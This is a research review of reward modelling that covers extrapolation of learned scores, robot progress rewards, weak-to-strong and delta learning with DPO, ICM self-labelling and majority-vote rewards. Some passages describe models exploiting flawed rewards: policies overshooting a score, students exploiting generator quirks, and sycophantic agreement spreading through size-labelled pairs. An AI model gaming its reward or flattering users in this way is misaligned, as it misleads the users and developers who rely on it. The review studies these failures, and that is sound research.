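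Xu and colleagues proved that the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t from the origin. The proof covers extremely wide two-layer networks trained to predict known values, not comparisons. In experiments with ordinary networks, predictions just outside the training range fell almost perfectly on straight lines.

Here is an invented example with one variable. Suppose an explanation with x worked examples has quality 10x − x², which peaks at five examples. The training responses have between zero and four. A small network can match the quality of all five kinds of response exactly:

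s(x) = 9·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 3)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope starts at 9 and drops by 2 at one, two and three examples. After that it stays at 3.

| Worked examples | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 27 |
| 6 | 24 | 30 |
| 8 | 16 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 42 |

The score ranks every training pair correctly. It also ranks the best response, which has five examples, above everything in the training set, so testing it on slightly better responses would not reveal a problem. But a policy trained to raise the score would keep adding examples until the explanation was worthless. Comparisons that include responses with more than five examples, such as one in which five examples beat eight, would expose the error, but the training set has none.

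Xu and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, the network learns the true function everywhere if that function is linear and the training data extend in all directions from the origin. Networks extrapolated much less well when the researchers held one input constant or restricted it to positive values. This requirement on the training data resembles the connectivity condition for comparisons but is stricter than the equivalent condition for a weighted sum of features.

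Layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, can stop the network from extrapolating in a straight line. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in extremely wide networks, a single such step keeps the output within fixed limits however far the input is from the training data. In the paper's experiments, networks without this step continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of normalized networks soon levelled off. Language models normally include normalization steps, so a reward model built from one is less likely to produce a score that grows without limit. The score can still be wrong, however. If it levelled off at 27 in the example, the worthless explanation with ten examples would tie with the best one.

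Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as complex inputs such as images became less familiar, a network's predictions often drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. They did not test reward models. If a reward model behaved this way, an exceptionally good but unfamiliar response could get a middling score, lower than an ordinary one's. Training would then do little to encourage such responses, whereas a score that kept rising would push the policy too far.

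### Robot reward models that miss failures

Recent reward models for robots take a video of an attempt and the instruction as input, and estimate how well the robot is doing. Many are trained on successful attempts to predict the fraction of the video that has passed, which is 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. In a successful video, progress nearly always increases with time, so these labels don't distinguish completing a task from appearing to be near the end of it.

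*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which calls for more data on robot failures, tested three reward models against people's judgments of real robots. ReWiND learned from videos of successes and altered copies that stood in for failures. Dopamine was a vision-language model trained further on progress labels, and GVL was a prompt for GPT-5. All three ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it down, but only 52% to 62% on tasks that involved using a tool, compared with 50% for guessing.

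The scores kept rising while the robot visibly failed. In one video, the robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, but it knocked the lid into the bowl. In another, ReWiND and GVL kept raising the score as the robot spilled the nuts it was pouring beside the plate.

Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of real failures in the training data. They also consider whether the models lack information such as force and touch, but note that people judged the robots accurately without it. They tested a remedy only on GVL, by prompting it with examples of failures from the same tasks, and didn't retrain a reward model on failures. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for a failed attempt improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

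In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns to estimate progress from successful attempts, and it also learns to pick the better of two videos. The pairs include successes against failures, attempts at the right task against attempts at the wrong one, and normal videos against partly reversed ones. These comparisons let the model learn from failures even when nobody can say how much progress they represent.

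To find out what each part of the model contributed, the researchers trained versions without some of the parts and tested all the versions on unfamiliar scenes. A perfect score is 1 in the table's first two columns of results.

| Training | Tracking progress in successful videos | Ranking failed, partial and successful attempts | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
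| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

A test on successful videos would have shown almost no difference between the three versions. Comparisons helped even without real failures, and adding them helped more.

The full model also worked better as a reward, raising a robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%. Another model, RoboReward, raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

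These results cover unfamiliar scenes and behaviour worse than the demonstrations, but not behaviour better than them. Robometer's progress score can't exceed 1, the value at the end of an expert demonstration, so a robot that finished the task more skilfully than the expert could not get a higher final score.

### Language reward models with weak teachers

In language, most of the related evidence concerns weak labels, not strong responses. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn from the labels of a weaker one and end up better than its teacher. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

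(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 65% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between teacher and ceiling. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%.

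Reward modelling was the exception, and Burns and colleagues describe its results on comparisons of ChatGPT responses as "particularly poor". Extra training without labels helped most, but the student remained far below the ceiling. The weak teacher's errors depend on the example, so they are more like the systematic errors of human raters than like random flips. The test may be too easy in one respect, because the larger model had already read much human writing of the quality it was supposed to recognize. A model judging work beyond human ability would have no such examples.

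Weak labels also differ from weak responses, such as those in Geng and colleagues' pairs, because a student with a poor teacher may still be trained on excellent responses. Easy-to-hard generalization, which Burns and colleagues describe, is closer to the problem of judging better responses. The teacher labels easy examples reliably but can't label hard ones, so the student has to extend what it learned from the easy examples to the hard ones.

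In a follow-up, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the weak-to-strong method on unfamiliar comparisons. They used language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to teach reward models with 8 billion. They trained each reward model on one public preference dataset and tested it on others of the same broad type, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

With the plain method, the student was more accurate than its teacher in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets, a better result than the paper's title suggests, although the gain was sometimes less than a percentage point. On average, the students were 1.0 point below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on other datasets. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 would have remained even if the students had learned from the original labels.

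Le and colleagues reduced the gap to 5.5 points by penalizing changes to the student's internal representations of responses during training. This removed most of the loss due to weak labels. One student trained this way improved on its own dataset and one other, but was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on a third. The datasets differ in their prompts, writing styles and annotators, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the lower accuracy. The researchers also didn't select the test responses for being better than the training ones.

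## Training language models on pairs in which neither answer is right

Researchers usually test extrapolation less directly in language models than in games. They train a language model on the comparisons, usually with DPO, and see whether its own answers improve, instead of checking a reward model on better responses. If the model's answers end up better than every response it trained on, much as some game-playing agents outperformed the ranked demonstrations they learned from, training on the preferences moved it in a useful direction. The training may only have brought out abilities the model already had, but that would still help where nobody can supply good answers.

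### Ranking wrong answers

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a model on pairs in which both answers were wrong, using four tasks where an answer can be more or less wrong. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of 11. For puzzles with three blanks, they counted the correct blanks. For biographies, they measured the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. For commonsense questions, they used another model's estimate of how plausible each answer was.

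These measures mostly depend on knowing the right answer, so Yao and colleagues used them mainly to check rankings that language models produced without knowing it. The ranking methods included counting how often an answer recurred among ten attempts and asking a model to score each answer from 0 to 5. On average, the rankings agreed with the measures 55.3% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The best method, which used GPT-4o's scores and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps, reached 70.9%. GPT-4o was about a fifth less accurate when it ranked its own wrong answers.

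The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 4,000 pairs at a time. Averaged over tasks and ranking methods, the share of correct answers rose by 4.5 percentage points, and the remaining wrong answers became less wrong. In the best run on the route task, correct answers rose from 14% to 30%. Each test set had at most about 60 questions, so single figures like this are uncertain. The gains in accuracy hardly carried over to related tasks that the model had not trained on.

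More accurate rankings did not reliably produce more accurate models. On the route task, perfect rankings raised accuracy to only 18% or 23%, depending on which models had written the answers, while GPT-4o's best rankings raised it to 29% or 30%. GPT-4o's pairs were those with the largest gaps in score, so a clear difference between two answers may matter more than a few wrong labels. On three of the tasks, pairs of a right and a wrong answer still helped more, raising accuracy by up to 13 points on average, compared with 7 for the best pairs of wrong answers.

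### The delta learning hypothesis

The *delta* in the delta learning hypothesis is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. According to Geng and colleagues, for some natural pairs, imitating the chosen response would not help a model, but learning to prefer it to the rejected one makes the model better than the chosen response. They tested this on their filtered comparisons from weak models by training two stronger models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the chosen responses, and separately with DPO. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

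| Student | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The larger model gained only 0.6 points from DPO, but the same chosen responses cost it 7.8 points when it imitated them.

Another test used the 8B student's own answers as the chosen ones and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones, so no chosen answer was better than what the student could already write. The student's score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When the researchers swapped the labels, it fell to 63.2 instead. Both changes are small, but their directions match the hypothesis.

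### Preferring three headings to two

The largest effect came from an artificial test in which Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 | 2.9 |
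| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Geng and colleagues present the 81.1 as extrapolation. No response in those pairs had more than three headings, yet the student learned that more were better and produced far more than its examples contained or than it had produced before training. The controls rule out a general effect of DPO, since training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing and training on reversed pairs had the opposite effect.

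The same result can also be read as a warning, because the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which no reader would want. The training pairs would be identical if readers liked six headings best, since they would still prefer three to two. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, and nothing in the pairs indicates where to stop. The scorer that kept rewarding extra worked examples after they stopped helping had the same problem. But overshooting isn't unique to DPO, since the model that imitated responses with nine headings wrote almost 25.

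Such a result counts as a success only if the feature stays good as it increases. An answer to a mathematics problem can't be too correct, so benchmarks with known answers test the hypothesis better than headings do.

### A cheap alternative to Tülu 3

Geng and colleagues ran that test at a realistic scale. The developers of Tülu 3, an open language model, had collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but replaced the responses with pairs from two small Qwen 2.5 models, labelled by model size. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original Tülu 3 comparisons raised it to 63.0.

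The model that wrote the chosen responses was about as good as the student on average, but not on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model behind the chosen responses | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a language model) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
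| DROP (reading) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |

The IFEval result is evidence that a student can learn from weak answers, because the student gained 7.3 points even though it was already better than the model that wrote the chosen responses. On PopQA and DROP, where that model was far weaker than the student, the student improved only slightly. The gain on MATH is not evidence of learning from weak answers, since the chosen responses there came from a model twice as accurate as the student.

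Training on responses from an even weaker pair of models, with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, raised the average to 59.3, although the model that produced the chosen responses averaged only 45.8.

Geng and colleagues built a dataset from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models to see which pairs work best, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Students improved more as the average gap in rating grew to about 0.55, but wider gaps made little difference. Once the chosen responses came from a model as good as the student, better ones also added little.

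The student got worse with two pairings, in which the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student became less likely to produce either response. Geng and colleagues suggest that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

### Later tests with weak pairs

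Sun, Zhang and colleagues found similar gains with a newer student, Qwen3-8B, in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026). They trained it separately on pairs from three families of weaker models. Its average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 or 77.2, depending on the family.

They also compared the labels with known answers. Across seven sources of pairs, both answers were wrong in most pairs, and exactly one was right in only 18% to 24%. In those pairs, the larger model had written the right answer about two thirds of the time on reasoning problems, and 85% to 89% of the time on questions that required searching for information. A student can therefore improve even when many labels are wrong and most pairs contain no correct answer. Two wrong answers may still differ in useful ways, such as how sensibly the model searched, but comparing labels with known answers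 doesn't measure this.

*Olmo 3* also uses pairs labelled by model size, and describes a clear contrast between chosen and rejected responses as critical for gains from DPO. These pairs improved different skills from pairs judged by GPT, so the team combined the two kinds.

### What two weak teachers can teach

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning works for a simple classifier. Each input is a random point in a space with d dimensions, and the correct label depends on which side of a plane the point lies. A model is a direction in this space, and its accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one:

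accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. On average, each training step moves the student along

θ(better teacher) − θ(worse teacher)

where each θ is a teacher's direction, scaled to length 1. The better teacher's direction is closer to the true one, so this difference always points partly the right way, however bad both teachers are.

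The difference also contains the teachers' errors. Training initially improves the student if

(α(better) − α(worse)) · (1 − α(student)²) > α(student) · overlap

where the overlap measures how far the errors in the difference line up with errors the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers satisfy the condition. The theorem also requires sufficiently large batches, a small learning rate and a limited number of steps.

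The guaranteed improvement can be very small. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student can reach at most 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up at 57%, worse than either teacher, because the teachers' errors eventually outweigh what it had learned before this training.

Training works better when the teachers make related mistakes, because subtraction cancels what they have in common. If both teachers err in the same direction, the worse one further than the better one, and the student's own errors are unrelated to theirs, the student can reach 87%. Real models from one family probably share many mistakes, which may be one reason pairing them works.

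Sun, Zhang and colleagues report a failure that fits this explanation. Training on pairs from the ZeroSearch family of models lowered the student's score on a search task by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch's developers trained the models with simulated search engines, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences between the simulations led the two models to learn different things.

The condition fails if the better teacher has more of a fault that the student shares. For example, if the larger model is wordier than the smaller one and the student is already too wordy, each training step makes the student wordier. Such an overlap is unlikely under the proof's assumption that teachers are drawn at random, but developers don't choose their models that way.

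### Pairs that prefer the wrong answer

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much correctness contributes to the gains. A 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. The researchers then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on one of four kinds of preference pair: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct.

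All four students, including the one that learned to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones, beat the starting model's 71.1% on mathematics, with scores between 71.9% and 73.0%. The student that learned to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones scored highest, and the one that learned to prefer some incorrect solutions to others scored lowest.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The two don't always match, since a well-reasoned solution can have an error in its last line and a muddled one can still reach the correct answer. This explains why pairs with equally correct answers can help. It is less convincing for pairs in which the wrong answer is preferred, since correct solutions presumably contain better reasoning on average.

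At the first step of DPO, swapping the labels on a pair exactly reverses the update. If the gain had come from the difference between right and wrong solutions, preferring the wrong ones should have caused a loss, as swapping the labels did in Geng and colleagues' controls. So at least part of the gain must have come from something else. Students may benefit from moving away from the rejected response, whatever the chosen one is. DPO often lowers the probability of the rejected response more than it raises that of the chosen one, and here a smaller model had written both. On science questions, students did slightly better when the rejected solution was incorrect (57.3% and 57.1%) than when it was correct (56.7% and 56.6%). But these differences are small, as is the smallest gain in mathematics (0.8 points), so chance may also have played a part. Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned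 labels would help to separate these explanations.

Other experiments by Lee and colleagues support the idea that reasoning quality matters. They had a language model rate solutions on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps between the two solutions' ratings worked at least as well as training on all 16,500, and the gap in step-by-step coherence was the most consistently useful for choosing pairs. When they used stronger models to write the chosen solutions, the gaps in all five qualities generally widened, and the trained models improved more on science and coding but hardly more on mathematics.

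### When the label reveals the generator

If the same model writes every chosen response, a student can lower its loss by learning to recognize that model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single feature gives away. Suppose a share p(c) of the chosen model's responses have some feature, such as bullet points, and a share p(r) of the rejected model's do. If the models write independently, someone who sees only that feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

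½ + ½ · |p(c) − p(r)|

For example, suppose 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected responses have the feature. In 56% of pairs, only the chosen response has it, so picking the response with the feature correctly identifies the chosen one. In 38%, both responses have it or neither does, and a guess is right half the time. The total accuracy is 56% + 19% = 75%.

An average over all prompts can hide the problem. If one model uses bullet points more often in mathematics and the other uses them more often in coding by the same margin, bullet points don't predict the label overall but do predict it within each subject. A student can distinguish mathematics from coding, so it can exploit both patterns.

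Drawing responses from many models weakens the link between a feature such as bullet points and the label, because a model that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. Curci and colleagues prove that the feature then does not predict the label if labels depend only on quality and the feature is unrelated to quality. If better models tend to write longer responses, length will still predict the label.

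The formula measures how often a feature helps predict the label, not how much weight the feature gets. In the earlier example, a stock phrase appeared in 2% of one model's responses and 0.5% of the other's. The phrase predicted the label with only 50.75% accuracy, but it had more weight in the score than correctness did.

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took a dataset of responses written by many models and judged by a language model. They kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones from a fixed pair of models, labelled according to model size. They did this for five pairs. For four students, they also tried a mixture of nine models, using benchmark scores to decide which response to label as chosen. The table shows the change in each student's average score, in percentage points. The average covers four benchmarks for OLMo 2 1B and seven for the others.

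| Student | Many models, judged | Fixed pairs, on average | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The fixed pairs did little harm on average, but they fell well short of the original dataset. That dataset also had a judge, so the first two columns can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the variety of models. The last column, which isolates variety better, shows that variety helped three of the four students, but most of the original dataset's advantage remained.

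Students appear to have exploited the differences between generators. With fixed pairs, their accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses during training was about 27 percentage points higher, but their benchmark scores were worse. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. For two other datasets, a simple classifier used only formatting features of the solutions to mathematics problems, such as bold text and how the answer was marked. Its scores separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly in one dataset and fairly well in the other.

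This evidence is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the features and retrain the students. They also assume that chosen and rejected responses differ equally in quality in both kinds of data. But different models wrote the responses, so the fixed pairs may have been easier to tell apart partly because they differed more in quality.

An unwanted trait may also have spread this way in a released model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before it. Training on the size-labelled pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. If the larger generator agreed with users more readily than the smaller one, the size labels would have rewarded agreement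 without anyone intending it.

### Why the studies may disagree

Geng and colleagues found that training on answers from a fixed pair of models worked as well as training on a dataset built from many stronger models, but Curci and colleagues found that it worked far worse. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain Geng and colleagues' result. Much of the gain over the starting model comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model scores the answers, but without that benchmark the small Qwen models' pairs and the Tülu 3 data still tie, with gains of about 4.3 points each.

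The closest comparison is between two OLMo 2 students of different sizes. Geng and colleagues raised the 7B model's average from 50.0 to 55.0 with their small Qwen 2.5 models, while the dataset built by OLMo's developers raised it to 54.8. Curci and colleagues used the 1B model, the dataset designed for it, and five other pairs of generators, and saw changes between −0.88 and +0.67 points. Either the student's size or the choice of generators could explain the difference, since the five pairs did not include the Qwen 2.5 pair that Geng and colleagues used.

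OLMo 2 1B's score may also have fallen because the rejected responses were too strong, though Qwen2 1.5B's results don't fit this explanation. In the three pairs that lowered OLMo 2 1B's score, the model that wrote the rejected responses solved at least 67% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 52% for OLMo 2 1B. Geng and colleagues had suspected that such pairs teach a student to avoid good behaviour. But Qwen2 1.5B started at a similar level and gained most from two of the same three pairs.

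Students trained on fixed pairs often got worse at learning rates that suited the original dataset, so Curci and colleagues also tried much lower ones. One would expect this sensitivity to learning rate from the simple classifier's behavior, since its accuracy rises briefly and then falls if training goes too far.

Variety alone does not guarantee success either. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three of their reasoning pairs at once, it scored 74.9. The three students trained on one pair each averaged 75.1, and the best of them scored 77.2. A developer with a fixed pair would therefore need a way to test whether it is a good one, and open-ended tasks have no answer key to test it with.

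### Why implicit reward models depend on wording

Most of these students trained with DPO, which makes those students implicit reward models too. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on general chat comparisons. The table shows how often each type ranked unseen pairs correctly, averaged over six underlying language models.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
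| Same source as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues explain the first two rows by working out how training on one pair changes the score of another response. To simplify the calculation, they hold the network's internal representations fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

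h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where each h is the list of numbers that represents a prompt and response inside the network. The new response gains if its representation is more like the chosen one's than the rejected one's. Two responses with the same meaning usually have similar representations, so they gain together even if they share no words.

In an implicit reward model, the effect of training on one response's score for another also depends on which words the two share. Shared words tend to make the scores move in the same direction. Where the responses use different words that would each have been likely in the other's place, the effect can be negative, so raising the score of "Yes, I agree" may lower the score of a paraphrase.

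In the simplest case, each response is one word. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected words, so the constant that makes all probabilities add up to 1 cancels out. With fixed representations, training therefore adjusts only words that appear in the training pairs. The relative probability of any two other words doesn't change, so the implicit reward model scores them equally and is right exactly 50% of the time. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the representations are well organized.

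The effect also appears when training updates the whole network. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned this preference perfectly on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2%, far worse than guessing.

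A dependence on wording could make DPO especially vulnerable to the problem Curci and colleagues describe, because two fixed generators differ in the words they use most as well as in quality. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs might rely less on those words, though it could still learn to favour length or formatting. Razin and colleagues suggest that the dependence on wording is one reason DPO often produces worse policies than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit reward models were almost ten points more accurate than the explicit ones. Wording doesn't explain this difference, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future research.

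## Reward signals built from a model's own agreement and confidence

Most of the labels described so far came from annotators, a judge, or a rule about the sizes of two other models. A model can also label its own training data, based on whether its answers agree with one another or how confident it is in them. Both signals are available even for questions that nobody can answer, but a model's answers can be consistent or confident even when they are wrong.

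### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a dataset without human help. It starts with a list of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and looks for the set of true-or-false labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

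P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each claim, a pretrained language model (one trained only to continue text) takes all the other claims and their labels as input and assigns a probability to that claim's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The number α, between 20 and 50, sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

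There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give eight claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim, favouring those with a logical link to claims that already have labels. The search can also return to a labelled claim and correct it.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable, given all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the best one.
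5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Then return to step 2.

With the published settings, the search accepts a drop of 2 points 82% of the time at the first step and 21% of the time at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps it escape a poor start.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and the second says that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. In two of them, the more harmless options are honesty and hacking, or lying and correct code, so the labels predict one another badly. In the other two, they are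 honesty and correct code, or lying and hacking. Both of these sets are logically consistent, so the choice between them depends on what the model has learned about the word "harmless" from its training text.

### Training on the labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on the labels that ICM found and compared them with models trained on the datasets' own labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the dataset's labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
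|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |

People labeled only about 60% of the blog posts correctly, so training on their labels would have limited the model. The last task has no correct reference, and its test labels are the majority choice of four annotators, while each training label came from one. ICM may have done better there partly because single annotators make more random errors.

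The researchers then labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a reward model on them. The data were too long for the model to process all at once, so they used a variant of ICM that splits the pairs into groups, trains a copy of the model on all but one group, relabels the remaining group, and repeats. The reward model averaged 79% on RewardBench. It beat one trained on 512 human labels, but not one trained on 5,000. The largest differences were on two difficult parts of the benchmark. On one of these, in mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

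Finally, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against the ICM reward model and another against a reward model trained on human labels. The two policies tied on average. The ICM policy did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where they suspect the human labels were especially good. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both policies, so any preference it shares with the ICM reward model would have favoured the ICM policy.

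### Concepts the model doesn't have in mind

ICM fails when the wanted concept isn't "salient", meaning that the pretrained model doesn't connect it with the task description. Wen and colleagues showed this by generating pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeling the sun poem as better in every pair. When the task was described only as picking the better poem, ICM did no better than chance. The model judges poems by other criteria, and labels that follow those criteria can still be coherent. Developers who want something unusual, such as a particular house style, would face the same problem.

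Common moral judgments seem to be salient. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to four open models. On a sample of everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels matched crowdsourced ones at least 81% of the time for every model. On a second benchmark, results varied with the type of question. For Mistral 7B, ICM raised agreement from 67% to 96% on commonsense cases, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian ones, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The utilitarian pairs can also be very close. In one, a younger brother either giggles through hide-and-seek or is tired enough afterwards to nap without whining.

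A first reward model, trained on 4,000 ICM labels, labelled the rest of about 199,000 examples to train a final one. The final model agreed with 71.3% to 75.4% of unseen human judgments, and a policy trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained against a human-labelled reward model. The reference labels were people's opinions, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those people. In the second benchmark, they were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, whose views are probably well represented in the models' training text.

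### Rewarding the majority answer

For questions with short answers, the reward can come from a majority vote over a model's own responses. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer six times and the right answer four times. Each response that matches the majority gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. A common learning algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.6, from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.49. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

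| Answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Push from the vote | Push with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | 1 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| Right | 4 | 0 | −1.22 | +1.22 |

When the wrong answer wins the vote, the update is the exact opposite of the one a correct reference would give. If training then lowers the chance of the right answer from 40% to 30%, the chance that the wrong answer wins the next vote of ten answers rises from 63% to 85%.

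Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive a formula for this feedback. Let p be the chance of a right answer, C the number of right answers among an odd number K of responses, and η the learning rate. If there is only one wrong answer, p changes at the rate

η · p(1 − p) · average of ±√[C(K − C)] / K

with a plus when the right answer wins the vote and a minus when it loses. The average is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. A question that starts at 60% therefore drifts towards 100%, and one that starts at 40% drifts towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* makes the same point for any number of answers: the 2025 paper proves that rewarding the majority drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right. According to Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, the right answer is often in the minority in complex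 reasoning.

### How a model can learn from wrong votes

The method nevertheless produced large gains. Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from each of four benchmarks, without the answers, and tested them on the same questions. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 31.1 to 54.9, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 26.8 to 35.0. Some of the Qwen gain may have little to do with voting, since the same model improved when its rewards were random. But after training, the Qwen model's single answers were more accurate than its majority votes had been before, so training must have done more than make each question's most common answer more common.

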